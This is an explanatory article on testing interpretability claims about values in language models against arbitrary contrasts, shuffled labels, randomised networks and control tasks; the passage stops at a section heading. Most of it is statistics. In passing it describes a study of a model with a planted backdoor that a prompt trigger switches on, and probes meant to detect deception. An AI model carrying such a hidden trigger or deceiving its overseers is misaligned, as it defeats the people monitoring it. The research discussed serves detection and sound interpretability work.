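# Testing claims about value representations in large language models against arbitrary contrasts

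## What a contrast between prompts measures, and what a baseline must rule out

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Much recent research tries to find out what such a network encodes by measuring its internal activity as it reads, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. Researchers often study values this way, asking whether and where a model represents concepts such as honesty, fairness or harm. They usually give the model one set of prompts that involve the concept and another set that do not, then look for parts of the network whose activity differs. But two sets of prompts always differ in more than one way, and a modern network has so many measurable parts that some will respond differently to almost any two sets. A finding therefore needs a baseline, which is the same analysis run on something that lacks the concept.

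### Units and contrasts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a second block transforms each token's list on its own. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A unit here is any component whose activity a researcher can measure: a neuron, one coordinate of a layer's output, an attention head, or a feature extracted by a separate algorithm. A unit's activation is its value on a given token. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model, has 34 layers with 2,560 coordinates each, which makes 87,040 units in the layers' outputs alone.

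Neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The arithmetic of the residual stream gives no special status to its individual coordinates, so a model can encode a concept along a direction that involves many of them. A single difference between two sets of prompts can then shift thousands of coordinates slightly.

A contrast compares a model's activity on two sets of prompts. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used a standard form of this comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they took 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and the other nearly identical but ungrammatical. They recorded every unit's activation at the last token of each sentence and took the absolute value. For each unit, they then compared the two sets of activations with a t-test, which measures the difference between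 two averages relative to the scatter around them. They kept the 1% of units with the largest test statistic. In Gemma 3 4B, this rule selects 870 units whatever the prompts are, whereas the number selected by a significance threshold would vary.

The method comes from brain imaging, where researchers call it a localizer. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A positive condition engages the function under study, a negative condition engages it little or not at all, and subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the two have in common. To locate reasoning about other minds, for example, the paper compares ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. The subtraction leaves every difference between the two conditions, including any the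 researcher did not intend.

Take an invented pair for honesty:

- Nina told her boss the truth about the missing money.
- Nina lied to her boss about the missing money.

The two sentences differ in honesty, but they also differ in other ways. Only the first contains the word "truth", and only the second contains "lied". The first is a word longer, so its ending sits at a different position, and it has a direct object where the second has a preposition. The second reports a wrong, has an unpleasant tone and makes Nina a suspect. The two are likely to have different continuations, perhaps relief in one case and a dismissal in the other. They probably also differ in how often similar sentences appear in the training text, and so in how well the model predicts them. Averaging over a thousand pairs will remove the quirks of any single pair, but not the differences in tone, guilt or the vocabulary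 of lying, because these run in the same direction in nearly every pair.

Published designs control for some of this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) builds on a design in which both members of a pair contain the same factual statement as the model's reply, and only the preceding instruction changes, from honest to dishonest. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, learns to predict which instruction the model received. The researchers discard the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe cannot pick up whether the statement ends up true. Because the reply is the same in both cases, its wording cannot explain the probe's success, but the wording of the instruction still can. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports a test of published probes of this kind on texts without deceptive intent: sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong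 answers, a medieval peasant's view of the world, and a translation of somebody else's deceptive line. The probes often classified these texts as deceptive. Some of the texts contain false statements, so the probes may track falsehood or play-acting rather than just surface wording, but neither falsehood nor play-acting is the same as an intention to deceive.

### Significance, size and the number of tests

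A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really none. It depends heavily on the amount of data. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives the example of two groups with averages of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 5. The p-value for this same difference is 0.65 with three measurements in each group and 0.000001 with 300 in each.

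For two groups of equal size n and equal spread, the test statistic is t = d × √(n/2), where d is the effect size (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation). In the example, d stays at 0.4 while t rises from 0.49 to 4.9 as n grows. Researchers who generate prompts from templates can make n almost as large as they like.

Testing many units at once adds the problem of multiple comparisons. At a threshold of p < 0.05, one test in twenty comes out positive on average when there is no real difference, which would be about 4,350 false positives across the 87,040 coordinates of Gemma 3 4B. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.0000006, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole batch at or below 5%. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient. The researcher ranks the p-values and sets the cutoff so that,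 on average, no more than a chosen share (often 5%) of the units declared significant are false positives.

A brain scan of a dead salmon made the need for such corrections famous. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the fish in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Of the 8,064 small volumes (voxels) they searched, 16 passed an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would give about eight. After either type of correction, none passed, even at a threshold relaxed to 0.25. Bennett and colleagues published a full article under the same title in 2010, for which they also counted how many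 studies in their field made such corrections. They found that 193 of 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of the journal *NeuroImage* did, as did 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. The work won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about correcting brain scans.

The salmon was an easy case because its brain had no response to the photographs. Prompts that contain different tokens, such as "truth" and "lied", produce real differences in a great many units, and correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove real differences. *Augmenting Circadian Biology Research With Data Science* gives the example of two mice whose true average body temperatures are 36 and 36.05 °C. With enough readings, the difference becomes significant even after correction, but it remains trivial. In a language model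 with 87,040 coordinates and 1,000 prompts on each side, an effect of about d = 0.22 is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold, so many units can pass it even when the contrast has nothing to do with honesty.

### Five baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction between cases that a correction fixes and harder cases, in which a result is much larger than chance would produce but no larger than what the same method finds in a network with random weights. It recommends running the method on explicit alternatives and cautions that "different nulls answer different questions". Five alternatives matter for claims about values.

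| Baseline | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels "honest" and "dishonest" to the prompts at random | Is there any systematic difference between the sets? |
| Arbitrary contrast | Uses two sets that differ in something unrelated, such as tense or topic | Is the difference larger than an unrelated one? |
| Randomised network | Replaces the trained weights with random ones | Did training produce the difference? |
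| Random units | Intervenes on equally many units drawn at random | Do the selected units matter more than others? |
| Lexical floor | Trains a classifier on the words alone, without the model | Would the words suffice? |

When a baseline involves chance, the researcher repeats it B times and counts the number of repetitions, k, that give a result at least as strong as the real one. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so if all of twenty repetitions give weaker results, it is 1/21, or about 0.048.

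Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied a version of the shuffled-label test. They split the pairs for each phenomenon into halves, selected units from each half separately, and found that the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units. They then repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labeled "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what two random draws of 1% would share, so the original difference was systematic. But any recurring difference would make the selections just as stable, even a stray word in the second sentence of every pair. The 67 phenomena can also serve as contrasts for one another. Overlap between different phenomena ranged from 86.05% for two closely related kinds of agreement down to 0.05%, so the method was not just selecting a fixed group of units that react to everything.

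An arbitrary contrast is most needed when two groups of activations lie far apart, because many directions will then separate them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a model with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed the average difference between "yes" and "no" answers from a few question-and-answer pairs, which need not concern that behaviour. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. This is useful for a safety alarm, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents a particular concept until researchers have tested other directions in the same way.

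A language model with random weights still carries information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model. With BERT's weights randomised, a probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Different words enter even a random network as different numbers, and a classifier can use those differences.

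Comparisons with random units have supported some claims about selected units and undermined others. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues switched off the units they had selected (an ablation), accuracy on grammatical judgements fell by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for equally many random units. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing selected units in a model reproduced the naming errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. But disturbing random subsets of equal size reproduced the overall pattern equally well, so the identity of the units did not explain the match. The same check applies to directions. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), one probe on a Qwen model scored 0.685 at telling flagged from unflagged outputs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The top 5% of 100 random directions scored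 0.728 or more, so the probe's score was within the range that random directions reached.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example of a probe that could succeed on vocabulary alone. The probe distinguished two tasks in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, and reached maximum accuracy at every layer because the tasks used different words. Its accuracy therefore didn't show where in the network anything of interest happened. A related concern is that a probe may be memorising, which control tasks help test by giving words random labels.

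Passing one of these tests doesn't show that a contrast would pass the others. Suppose the honesty contrast had selected units that respond to the verb "lied". Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because the difference in wording is systematic, and ablating those units might well disrupt sentences about lying more than ablating random units would. Only the lexical floor, or new prompts that convey dishonesty in other words, would reveal the problem. The grammar study provides an empirical example of this independence, since Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship across phenomena between how consistently a contrast selected its units and how much damage removing them did. The average damage also ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek figure is lower than the average damage from removing random units across the seven models.

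### Decodable, localised, used

"The model represents honesty" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that honesty is decodable, meaning that the activations help predict whether the text is honest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there. But this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal.

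A claim that honesty is localised goes further, because it requires that certain units carry the concept and others do not, or do so much less. High accuracy at one layer cannot establish this unless accuracy is low elsewhere. In Chameleon-7B, even a probe restricted to a single direction was informative from the input through layer 15, while intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. Joshi and colleagues point out that if removing a set of components changes the behaviour, this shows the effect of that particular removal but does not yet prove that the location is unique. Large networks hold much of their information in several places, so removing a different set might have the same effect.

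To show that a model uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that what a probe can decode and what the model uses can differ greatly within one network, a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the object tokens with those from another image flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

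Intervention results can also mislead. If behaviour survives the removal of some information, the model may still have been using that information, with a redundant copy taking over. A clear effect doesn't establish what the component was doing either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a parallel with zebra finches. Silencing one song region of the brain stops the singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupted circuits further downstream, so the immediate loss of song overstated what the region itself contributed.

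## How many units an arbitrary contrast makes significant

An arbitrary contrast can make most of a network's units significant, given enough prompts. The share depends mainly on the number of prompts and on how far the contrast shifts a typical unit. With thousands of prompts, neither the choice of correction for multiple comparisons nor the size of the network changes the share much. Few direct measurements exist, so a calculation is the best starting point.

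### A calculation for Gemma 3 4B

Besides the 87,040 coordinates of its layers' outputs, Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons inside the feedforward block of each of its 34 layers, or 348,160 in total. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched all of these neurons for ones that predict false answers.

Suppose a researcher runs n matched pairs of prompts through the model. For each neuron, the researcher takes the difference in activation within every pair, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The result is the effect size d for paired data, and the test statistic is z = d × √n. The Bonferroni correction sets the p-value threshold at 0.05/348,160, or about 0.00000014, so a neuron counts as significant if its |z| is above 5.26.

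With shuffled labels, a coin toss decides which member of each pair counts as "honest". No systematic difference remains, so z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On average, 5% of the neurons, or 17,408, pass p < 0.05. An average of 0.05 neurons pass the Bonferroni threshold, so nearly all shuffles produce none.

The 17,408 is an average, and the count from a single shuffle can be far from it. If all the neurons varied independently, the count would usually be within about 250 of the average. But neurons are correlated with one another. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues' method selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it did not select. If neurons came in groups of 1,000 that varied identically, the standard deviation of the count would be about 4,000.

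One arbitrary contrast is between the same sentences in the past and the present tense. The texts differ, so most neurons will have some true average difference, however small. This example assumes that the true values of d follow a normal distribution across neurons, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the spread, s) of 0.2. The 0.2 is not based on a measurement. With this spread, about two thirds of neurons have a true effect smaller than 0.2 in either direction, and only about 1% have one larger than 0.5 in either direction.

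The test statistic of a randomly chosen neuron then varies for two reasons. Sampling noise contributes a variance of 1, and the true effects, multiplied by √n, contribute s²n, here 0.04n. The share of neurons beyond a threshold c is

share = 2 × (1 − Φ(c / √(1 + s²n))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 pairs, the square root is √41, or 6.40. Dividing 5.26 by 6.40 gives 0.82, and 41% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.82 standard deviations from its mean. That makes about 143,000 neurons. The same steps give the other entries.

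| Test | Shuffled labels | Arbitrary, 100 pairs | Arbitrary, 1,000 pairs | Arbitrary, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 5% | 38% | 76% | 92% |
| False discovery rate of 5% | almost none | 27% | 74% | 92% |
| Bonferroni | almost none | 2% | 41% | 79% |

The corrections don't remove these differences because the differences are real. But if a researcher ran an honesty contrast with 1,000 pairs and reported that 41% of neurons "respond to honesty", that share would be no larger than the share that respond to a change of tense.

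The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. The next table repeats the Bonferroni calculation for other values.

| Spread of true effects | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about one neuron | 0.5% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 11% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 41% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 74% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 87% | 96% |

The formula depends on s and n only through the product s²n, so doubling the spread has the same effect as quadrupling the number of pairs. Even a very mild contrast will make a large share of neurons significant if the researcher generates enough prompts from templates.

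Careful matching can raise the share of significant units further. The two members of a good pair share most of their words, so their activations tend to vary together across pairs, and the subtraction removes this common variation. If the two members' activations have correlation r, the paired d equals the ordinary d divided by √(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.9, an ordinary effect of 0.1 becomes a paired effect of 0.22.

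A researcher can avoid the dependence on n by counting neurons above a fixed effect size. With a spread of 0.2, the share of neurons whose measured d exceeds 0.5 is 2.5% with 100 pairs, 1.4% with 1,000 and 1.2% with 10,000, so more data makes the count smaller and more accurate. But the count still depends on the spread, which differs between contrasts.

### Published measurements

A limited search found no study that ran an arbitrary contrast through a language model and reported what share of units the contrast made significant. Two studies do report this share, but for contrasts meant to isolate something specific. The largest model in the work discussed below has 72 billion parameters, so this section has no direct evidence about models above 100 billion.

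*DPN-LE* (2026), which looks for neurons associated with personality traits, reports that for openness, 60% of the 14,336 neurons in one layer of a LLaMA model had an absolute d above 0.5, and 30% had one above 1. In a Qwen model the figures were 67% and 38%. A normal distribution with a spread of just under 1 closely reproduces the LLaMA figures, and one with a spread of about 1.2 reproduces the Qwen figures. The normal shape assumed above therefore looks reasonable, but the spread is five or six times as large as assumed. At a spread of 1, 60% of neurons would remain significant after Bonferroni correction with only 100 pairs.

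An arbitrary contrast might well have a smaller spread than this. In each model, *DPN-LE* uses the first layer in which the personality conditions separate, and that layer may respond more strongly than others. Some of the measured spread is sampling noise, and some may reflect personality. A researcher studying a different concept can still use the five traits as a makeshift baseline. The share of LLaMA neurons with d above 0.8 was 21% for agreeableness, 24% for conscientiousness, 29% for both extraversion and neuroticism, and 40% for openness. An honesty contrast that pushed 30% of the same neurons above 0.8 would be unremarkable beside these. Because the shares vary nearly twofold, a comparison with only one other contrast could make 30% look either high or low.

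The other measurement is less reliable. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) recorded the activity of GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on imitations by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 (83%) differed in activity between the original and the imitations at p < 0.05. Literary style has little to do with values, so this contrast is close to arbitrary for a study of honesty.

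Enkhbayar reports conflicting effect sizes. The average absolute d is about 0.1 and the largest is 1.4 in the text, but a table gives 0.45 and 3.12. If the distribution is roughly normal, as Enkhbayar describes it, then with about 155 text segments on each side, an average of 0.1 would make some 8% of neurons significant and an average of 0.45 about 69%. The segments also overlap, so they are not independent observations. A story of 14,000 words would yield only about fifty segments, not the 156 reported. The 83% figure is therefore best treated as an illustration.

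### What network size changes

A larger network raises the Bonferroni threshold only slightly, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off quickly. With 100 million units, far more than the number of neurons in any of the models above, |z| has to exceed about 6.2 instead of 5.26. With a spread of 0.2 and 1,000 pairs, as before, the share of units that pass drops from 41% to 33%, but the number that pass rises from 143,000 to 33 million.

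The number of units matters more when researchers have few prompts and report the best unit. With 20 prompt pairs and shuffled labels, the best of 348,160 independent neurons would have a Cohen's d of about 1.5, and the best of 100 million would have a d of about 2.2. An effect above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. With 1,000 pairs, the two values would fall to 0.15 and 0.18.

A rule that keeps the top 1% of units selects the same number of units for any contrast (3,482 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a million units in the larger network), but the selected units can still look impressive. In the tense example with 1,000 pairs, every neuron in the top 1% would have an absolute d above 0.52 and a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰. With shuffled labels, the cutoff for the top 1% would be only 0.08. A researcher who used only shuffled labels for comparison would therefore see a sixfold difference in the cutoff,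 even though the contrast was only about tense.

The calculation treats the spread as fixed, but the spread could change as networks grow. The closest evidence comes from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, in which Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) count neurons that recur in separately trained models rather than measure the spread. They ran two language models of similar size on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and correlated every feedforward neuron in one with every feedforward neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a match only if each had its highest correlation with the other. Across models from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, with 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five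 times as many matches, so matches make up a smaller share of larger networks.

A bigger network also offers more candidates, so chance alone might have produced this growth. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran two null tests. For the randomised-network null, they applied the same procedure to untrained models, with three random initialisations at each size. For the other, they kept the trained models but scrambled the order of one model's recorded activations, so each neuron kept its distribution of values but those values no longer lined up with the words that had caused them. The untrained models gave few matches, and the scrambled recordings gave between 20 and 100. Neither number grew systematically with network size. Between training runs of Pythia, a family of small research models, networks of 3,072 neurons had 51 matches before training and 517 after, while networks of 98,304 neurons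 had 106 and 5,178.

The scrambled null also shows why running a baseline is better than deriving one on paper. If all the correlations between two networks of N neurons each were independent random numbers after scrambling, any given pair would be the best in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2N − 1). There are N² pairs, so about N/2 would match by chance, which is at least 20,000 for networks of these sizes. The actual number was at most 100. The likely reason is, again, that neurons correlate with one another, so many neurons in one model have the same few best partners in the other.

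Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched neurons become more selective in larger models, while the rest do not. In language models, they measured selectivity by how much a neuron's effect on the output is concentrated on a few tokens. They explain both trends with a model of limited capacity. In this model, a network has more features to represent than neurons, and a feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β). The network does best when each of the most important features has its own neuron and the others share neurons. The number of features with their own neuron then grows as N^(1/β). They measured an exponent of 0.68 in Pythia, which implies a β of about 1.5.

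If this account is right, most neurons respond to a mixture of many things, and the share that do so grows with network size. These neurons would probably shift a little under almost any contrast. If they did, the share of neurons that an arbitrary contrast makes significant would not fall with scale. But Dravid and colleagues did not compare sets of prompts, so this remains a conjecture.

### Baselines that search as widely as the analysis

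When a researcher reports the best of 348,160 neurons, the baseline should also be the best of 348,160. If the baseline were instead the best of 500 neurons chosen at random, the best neuron from the full search would score higher more than 99.8% of the time, even if all the labels were meaningless, because it was selected from more candidates.

Selecting the best unit also inflates its apparent strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, partly by looking for single neurons that respond to concepts. In a representative model, the best neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to select them, but only about 2 on new sentences. (Like d, d′ measures the separation between two sets of responses in standard deviations.) A d′ of 2 would still be considered very strong in most fields, yet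 several concepts scored below the null that Wu and colleagues built from pseudo-concepts. Testing on new sentences corrects for luck in selection, but it doesn't measure how well a neuron can separate groups of sentences that have no real concept in common, so the second comparison, against pseudo-concepts, is also needed.

The baseline should also include the rule for ranking units, because that rule affects which units a search can find. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the size of a number in the prompt, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily. A criterion that allowed for other shapes also found neurons that peak at a middle value, which made up 43% of the selected neurons in one model. They then checked whether the peaked neurons respond the same way to "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the response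 curves for digits and words correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 on average. Randomly chosen neurons reached 0.30 to 0.51, rather than the zero one might expect from neurons with no special role.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that none of the usual ways of validating the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of learned features) controls the false discovery rate. It proposes knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature its own baseline in the form of a synthetic copy. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but the procedure that makes them doesn't use the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy does. The baseline therefore covers every feature searched and accounts for correlations between features. However, the test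 detects any association with the label, so features that respond to tense would pass it in a contrast of tenses.

### Calibrating a contrast

Calibration means checking whether the target contrast gives a stronger result than arbitrary contrasts do under the same analysis. One could calibrate the honesty contrast as follows.

1. Fix the analysis before looking at the result: the units, the token at which to record them, the test, the cutoff and the single number that will decide the comparison.
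2. Write B arbitrary contrasts on a variety of subjects. Each should have as many pairs as the honesty contrast, with prompts of the same length and format and about as many differing words within a pair.
3. Run every contrast through the whole analysis. If the researcher chose the best of 34 layers for honesty, each arbitrary contrast gets its own best layer as well.
4. For every contrast, record how many units pass, how large their effects are on prompts that played no part in the selection, and which units they are.
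5. Count the arbitrary contrasts, k, whose deciding number is at least as large as that of the honesty contrast. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1).

For example, if 7 of 99 arbitrary contrasts make at least as many neurons significant as honesty does, the p-value is 8/100, or 0.08. The added 1 counts the honesty contrast itself, which under the null hypothesis is one more draw from the same pool. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains, this keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level for any number of arbitrary contrasts. The number of contrasts only limits how small the p-value can get. The minimum is 0.0099 with a hundred contrasts and 1/6 with five, the number of random directions in one of Wu and colleagues' baselines. A researcher who tests ten values with a Bonferroni correction needs p-values of 0.005, which require at least 199 arbitrary contrasts. None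 of this requires retraining the model, and most of the work is writing good prompts.

The number of significant units is the easiest measure to compare but often the least informative. In the tense example with 1,000 pairs, about 143,000 neurons pass Bonferroni, and the strongest has a d of about 0.95. Suppose a model encoded honesty in just 50 neurons with a d of 2. Those neurons would be negligible in a count of 143,000 but would stand out in a comparison of the largest effects. A concept encoded in few neurons could make fewer units significant than an arbitrary change of topic does, so a low count is no evidence that the concept is absent.

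The overlap between selections from different contrasts shows whether the selected neurons are specific to one contrast. Two random selections of 3,482 neurons from 348,160 share about 35. This baseline is too low, because correlated neurons tend to be selected together and some neurons may respond to almost any change in the text. A better baseline is the overlap between pairs of arbitrary contrasts. If the honesty selection shares as many neurons with the tense and topic selections as those two share with each other, the method has probably picked up generally responsive neurons.

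### How arbitrary the contrast should be

The p-value only shows whether honesty stands out from this particular pool of contrasts. If the pool contains only trivial changes, almost any meaningful contrast will stand out. In the earlier example, where Nina either tells her boss the truth about the missing money or lies about it, possible controls range from distantly to closely related to the honesty contrast.

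| Control | Invented pair | Differences it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | Nina tells / told her boss about the missing money | Small changes in wording and grammar |
| Topic | Nina told her boss about the missing money / parcel | Subject matter |
| Tone | Nina had a lovely / dreadful day at work | Pleasantness |
| Other wrongdoing | Nina thanked / slapped her boss | Pleasantness, guilt and likely consequences |

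The first two are strictly arbitrary. The last two overlap with the defining features of a lie, or at least with features that usually accompany one. A result that exceeds those for the tense and topic contrasts shows that the model responds more strongly to the honesty sentences than to small, neutral edits, but it could still be responding to unpleasantness.

One objection to close controls is that they remove real signal. Lying is usually wrong, so a model might represent dishonesty partly through units that also respond to theft or violence. A control that also involves guilt would exclude these units as background, and a real representation could then fail the test. The grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues gives this objection some support. Using one of its two closely related kinds of agreement as the control for the other would have excluded most of the selected units, although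 the natural explanation is that the model handles both with the same mechanism.

If the honesty contrast does no better than the slapping contrast, the model may still represent dishonesty, but this measure has not separated dishonesty from wrongdoing in general. Researchers who claim to have found honesty units usually mean that they have made this separation, so the slapping contrast is the relevant control. The tone contrast may be enough for a weaker claim, such as that the model represents something morally relevant. Reporting the result against several controls, some more similar to the honesty contrast than others, lets readers see which claim it supports.

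Researchers can also check whether their controls are too strict by running a contrast whose representation nobody disputes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) recommends testing an acceptance rule on known positives as well as on nulls, because a rule that rejects everything would score perfectly on nulls alone. The contrast between Chinese and English text could serve as a known positive. In all 17 of Wu and colleagues' models, switching off the neurons most important for Chinese harmed the prediction of Chinese significantly more than that of English. If a calibration failed to pick out this contrast, its controls would be too strict.

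The same paper shows that beating easy baselines can mean little. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two small Pythia models and labelled each feature with the token that was most overrepresented as the next token when the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as frequent as usual. Sixteen null features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features, all failed, so the rule looked sound. The researchers then removed each of the most strongly associated features from the model's activity and measured whether predictions of its token suffered more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the features they could evaluate, and for 0.5% of control features with similar levels of activity. The association was therefore informative, but more than half of the evaluated features showed no specific effect on their token,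 even though they had passed.

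## Part-of-speech probes and random word labels

A probe uses all the coordinates of a layer at once, so unlike a single unit, it can succeed by memorising a separate answer for every word. A probe for honesty might learn only which verbs go with which label. Control tasks, the usual baseline for this problem, come from research on grammar.

### The control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories, such as singular noun. They distinguish a word type, such as "run", from its tokens, the individual occurrences of "run" in a text. Most types nearly always have the same part of speech, so if a token's type can be decoded from the activations, a probe can score well just by learning one tag per type.

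For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word type, with common tags more likely than rare ones. Every token of a type kept that tag in both the training and test text, whatever the context. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels and defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

Take a language with four words and two sentences, "The dogs run" and "The run ended".

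| Word | Real tag | Random tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun |
| dogs | noun | verb |
| run | verb in the first sentence, noun in the second | determiner |
| ended | verb | verb (by luck) |

A probe that uses only word identity, not context, can give each word only one tag. It gets all six tokens right on the control task but only five on the real one, because "run" needs two tags. Its selectivity is 83% − 100%, or −17 points. A probe that detects a token's grammatical role but not which word it is gets all six real tags right. On the control task, it has to give the same tag to "dogs" and the second "run", both nouns, and the same tag to the first "run" and "ended", both verbs. It gets at most four of six right, so its selectivity is +33 points. With thousands of words, its control accuracy would fall to about the share of the most common control tag.

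Shuffling the tags token by token would be a much weaker test. "Run" could be a noun in one place and a determiner in another, so a probe could memorise nothing that would help it beat chance on new text. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle for probes that sort the evidence available to a model into three classes. Across 13 models, accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and 0.332 on average with shuffled ones, where chance is 0.333. A probe that relied entirely on a few telltale words could have produced the same numbers. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, which leaves out the requirement that all tokens of a word share a label.

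### What the first control tasks found

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of a transformer's attention. Their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They compared linear probes, which score each tag with a weighted sum of the coordinates, with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
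|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one is far better at memorising random labels. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it didn't help here. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons helped, and it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

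A second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. Random tags don't fit this task, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always point to the word itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on real dependencies and 93.0 on the randomly assigned rules, so its selectivity was negative.

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two contextual layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from the first layer, and their linear probe did too, scoring 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second. But its selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 compared with 31.4. They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this. Selectivity is higher on the second layer because accuracy on the random tags is 6.0 points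 lower there. This could happen if the second layer only encoded word identity less clearly, so the comparison doesn't establish that it represents grammar better.

Li and Subramani (2025) later applied control tasks to 25 transformer models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. In the early layers, linear probes identified the dictionary form of English words ("walk" for "walked") with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but selectivity was close to zero. Probes for inflection, such as past tense or plural, had similar accuracy and a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. This gap may reflect a difference between the tasks rather than in what the models represent. Thousands of words share the past tense, but only a few share the dictionary form "walk", so learning dictionary forms is much like learning an arbitrary label for each word, which is almost the same as the control task. Li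 and Subramani note that part of the gap could arise because there are far more classes for dictionary forms than for inflections.

### The case against penalising memorisation

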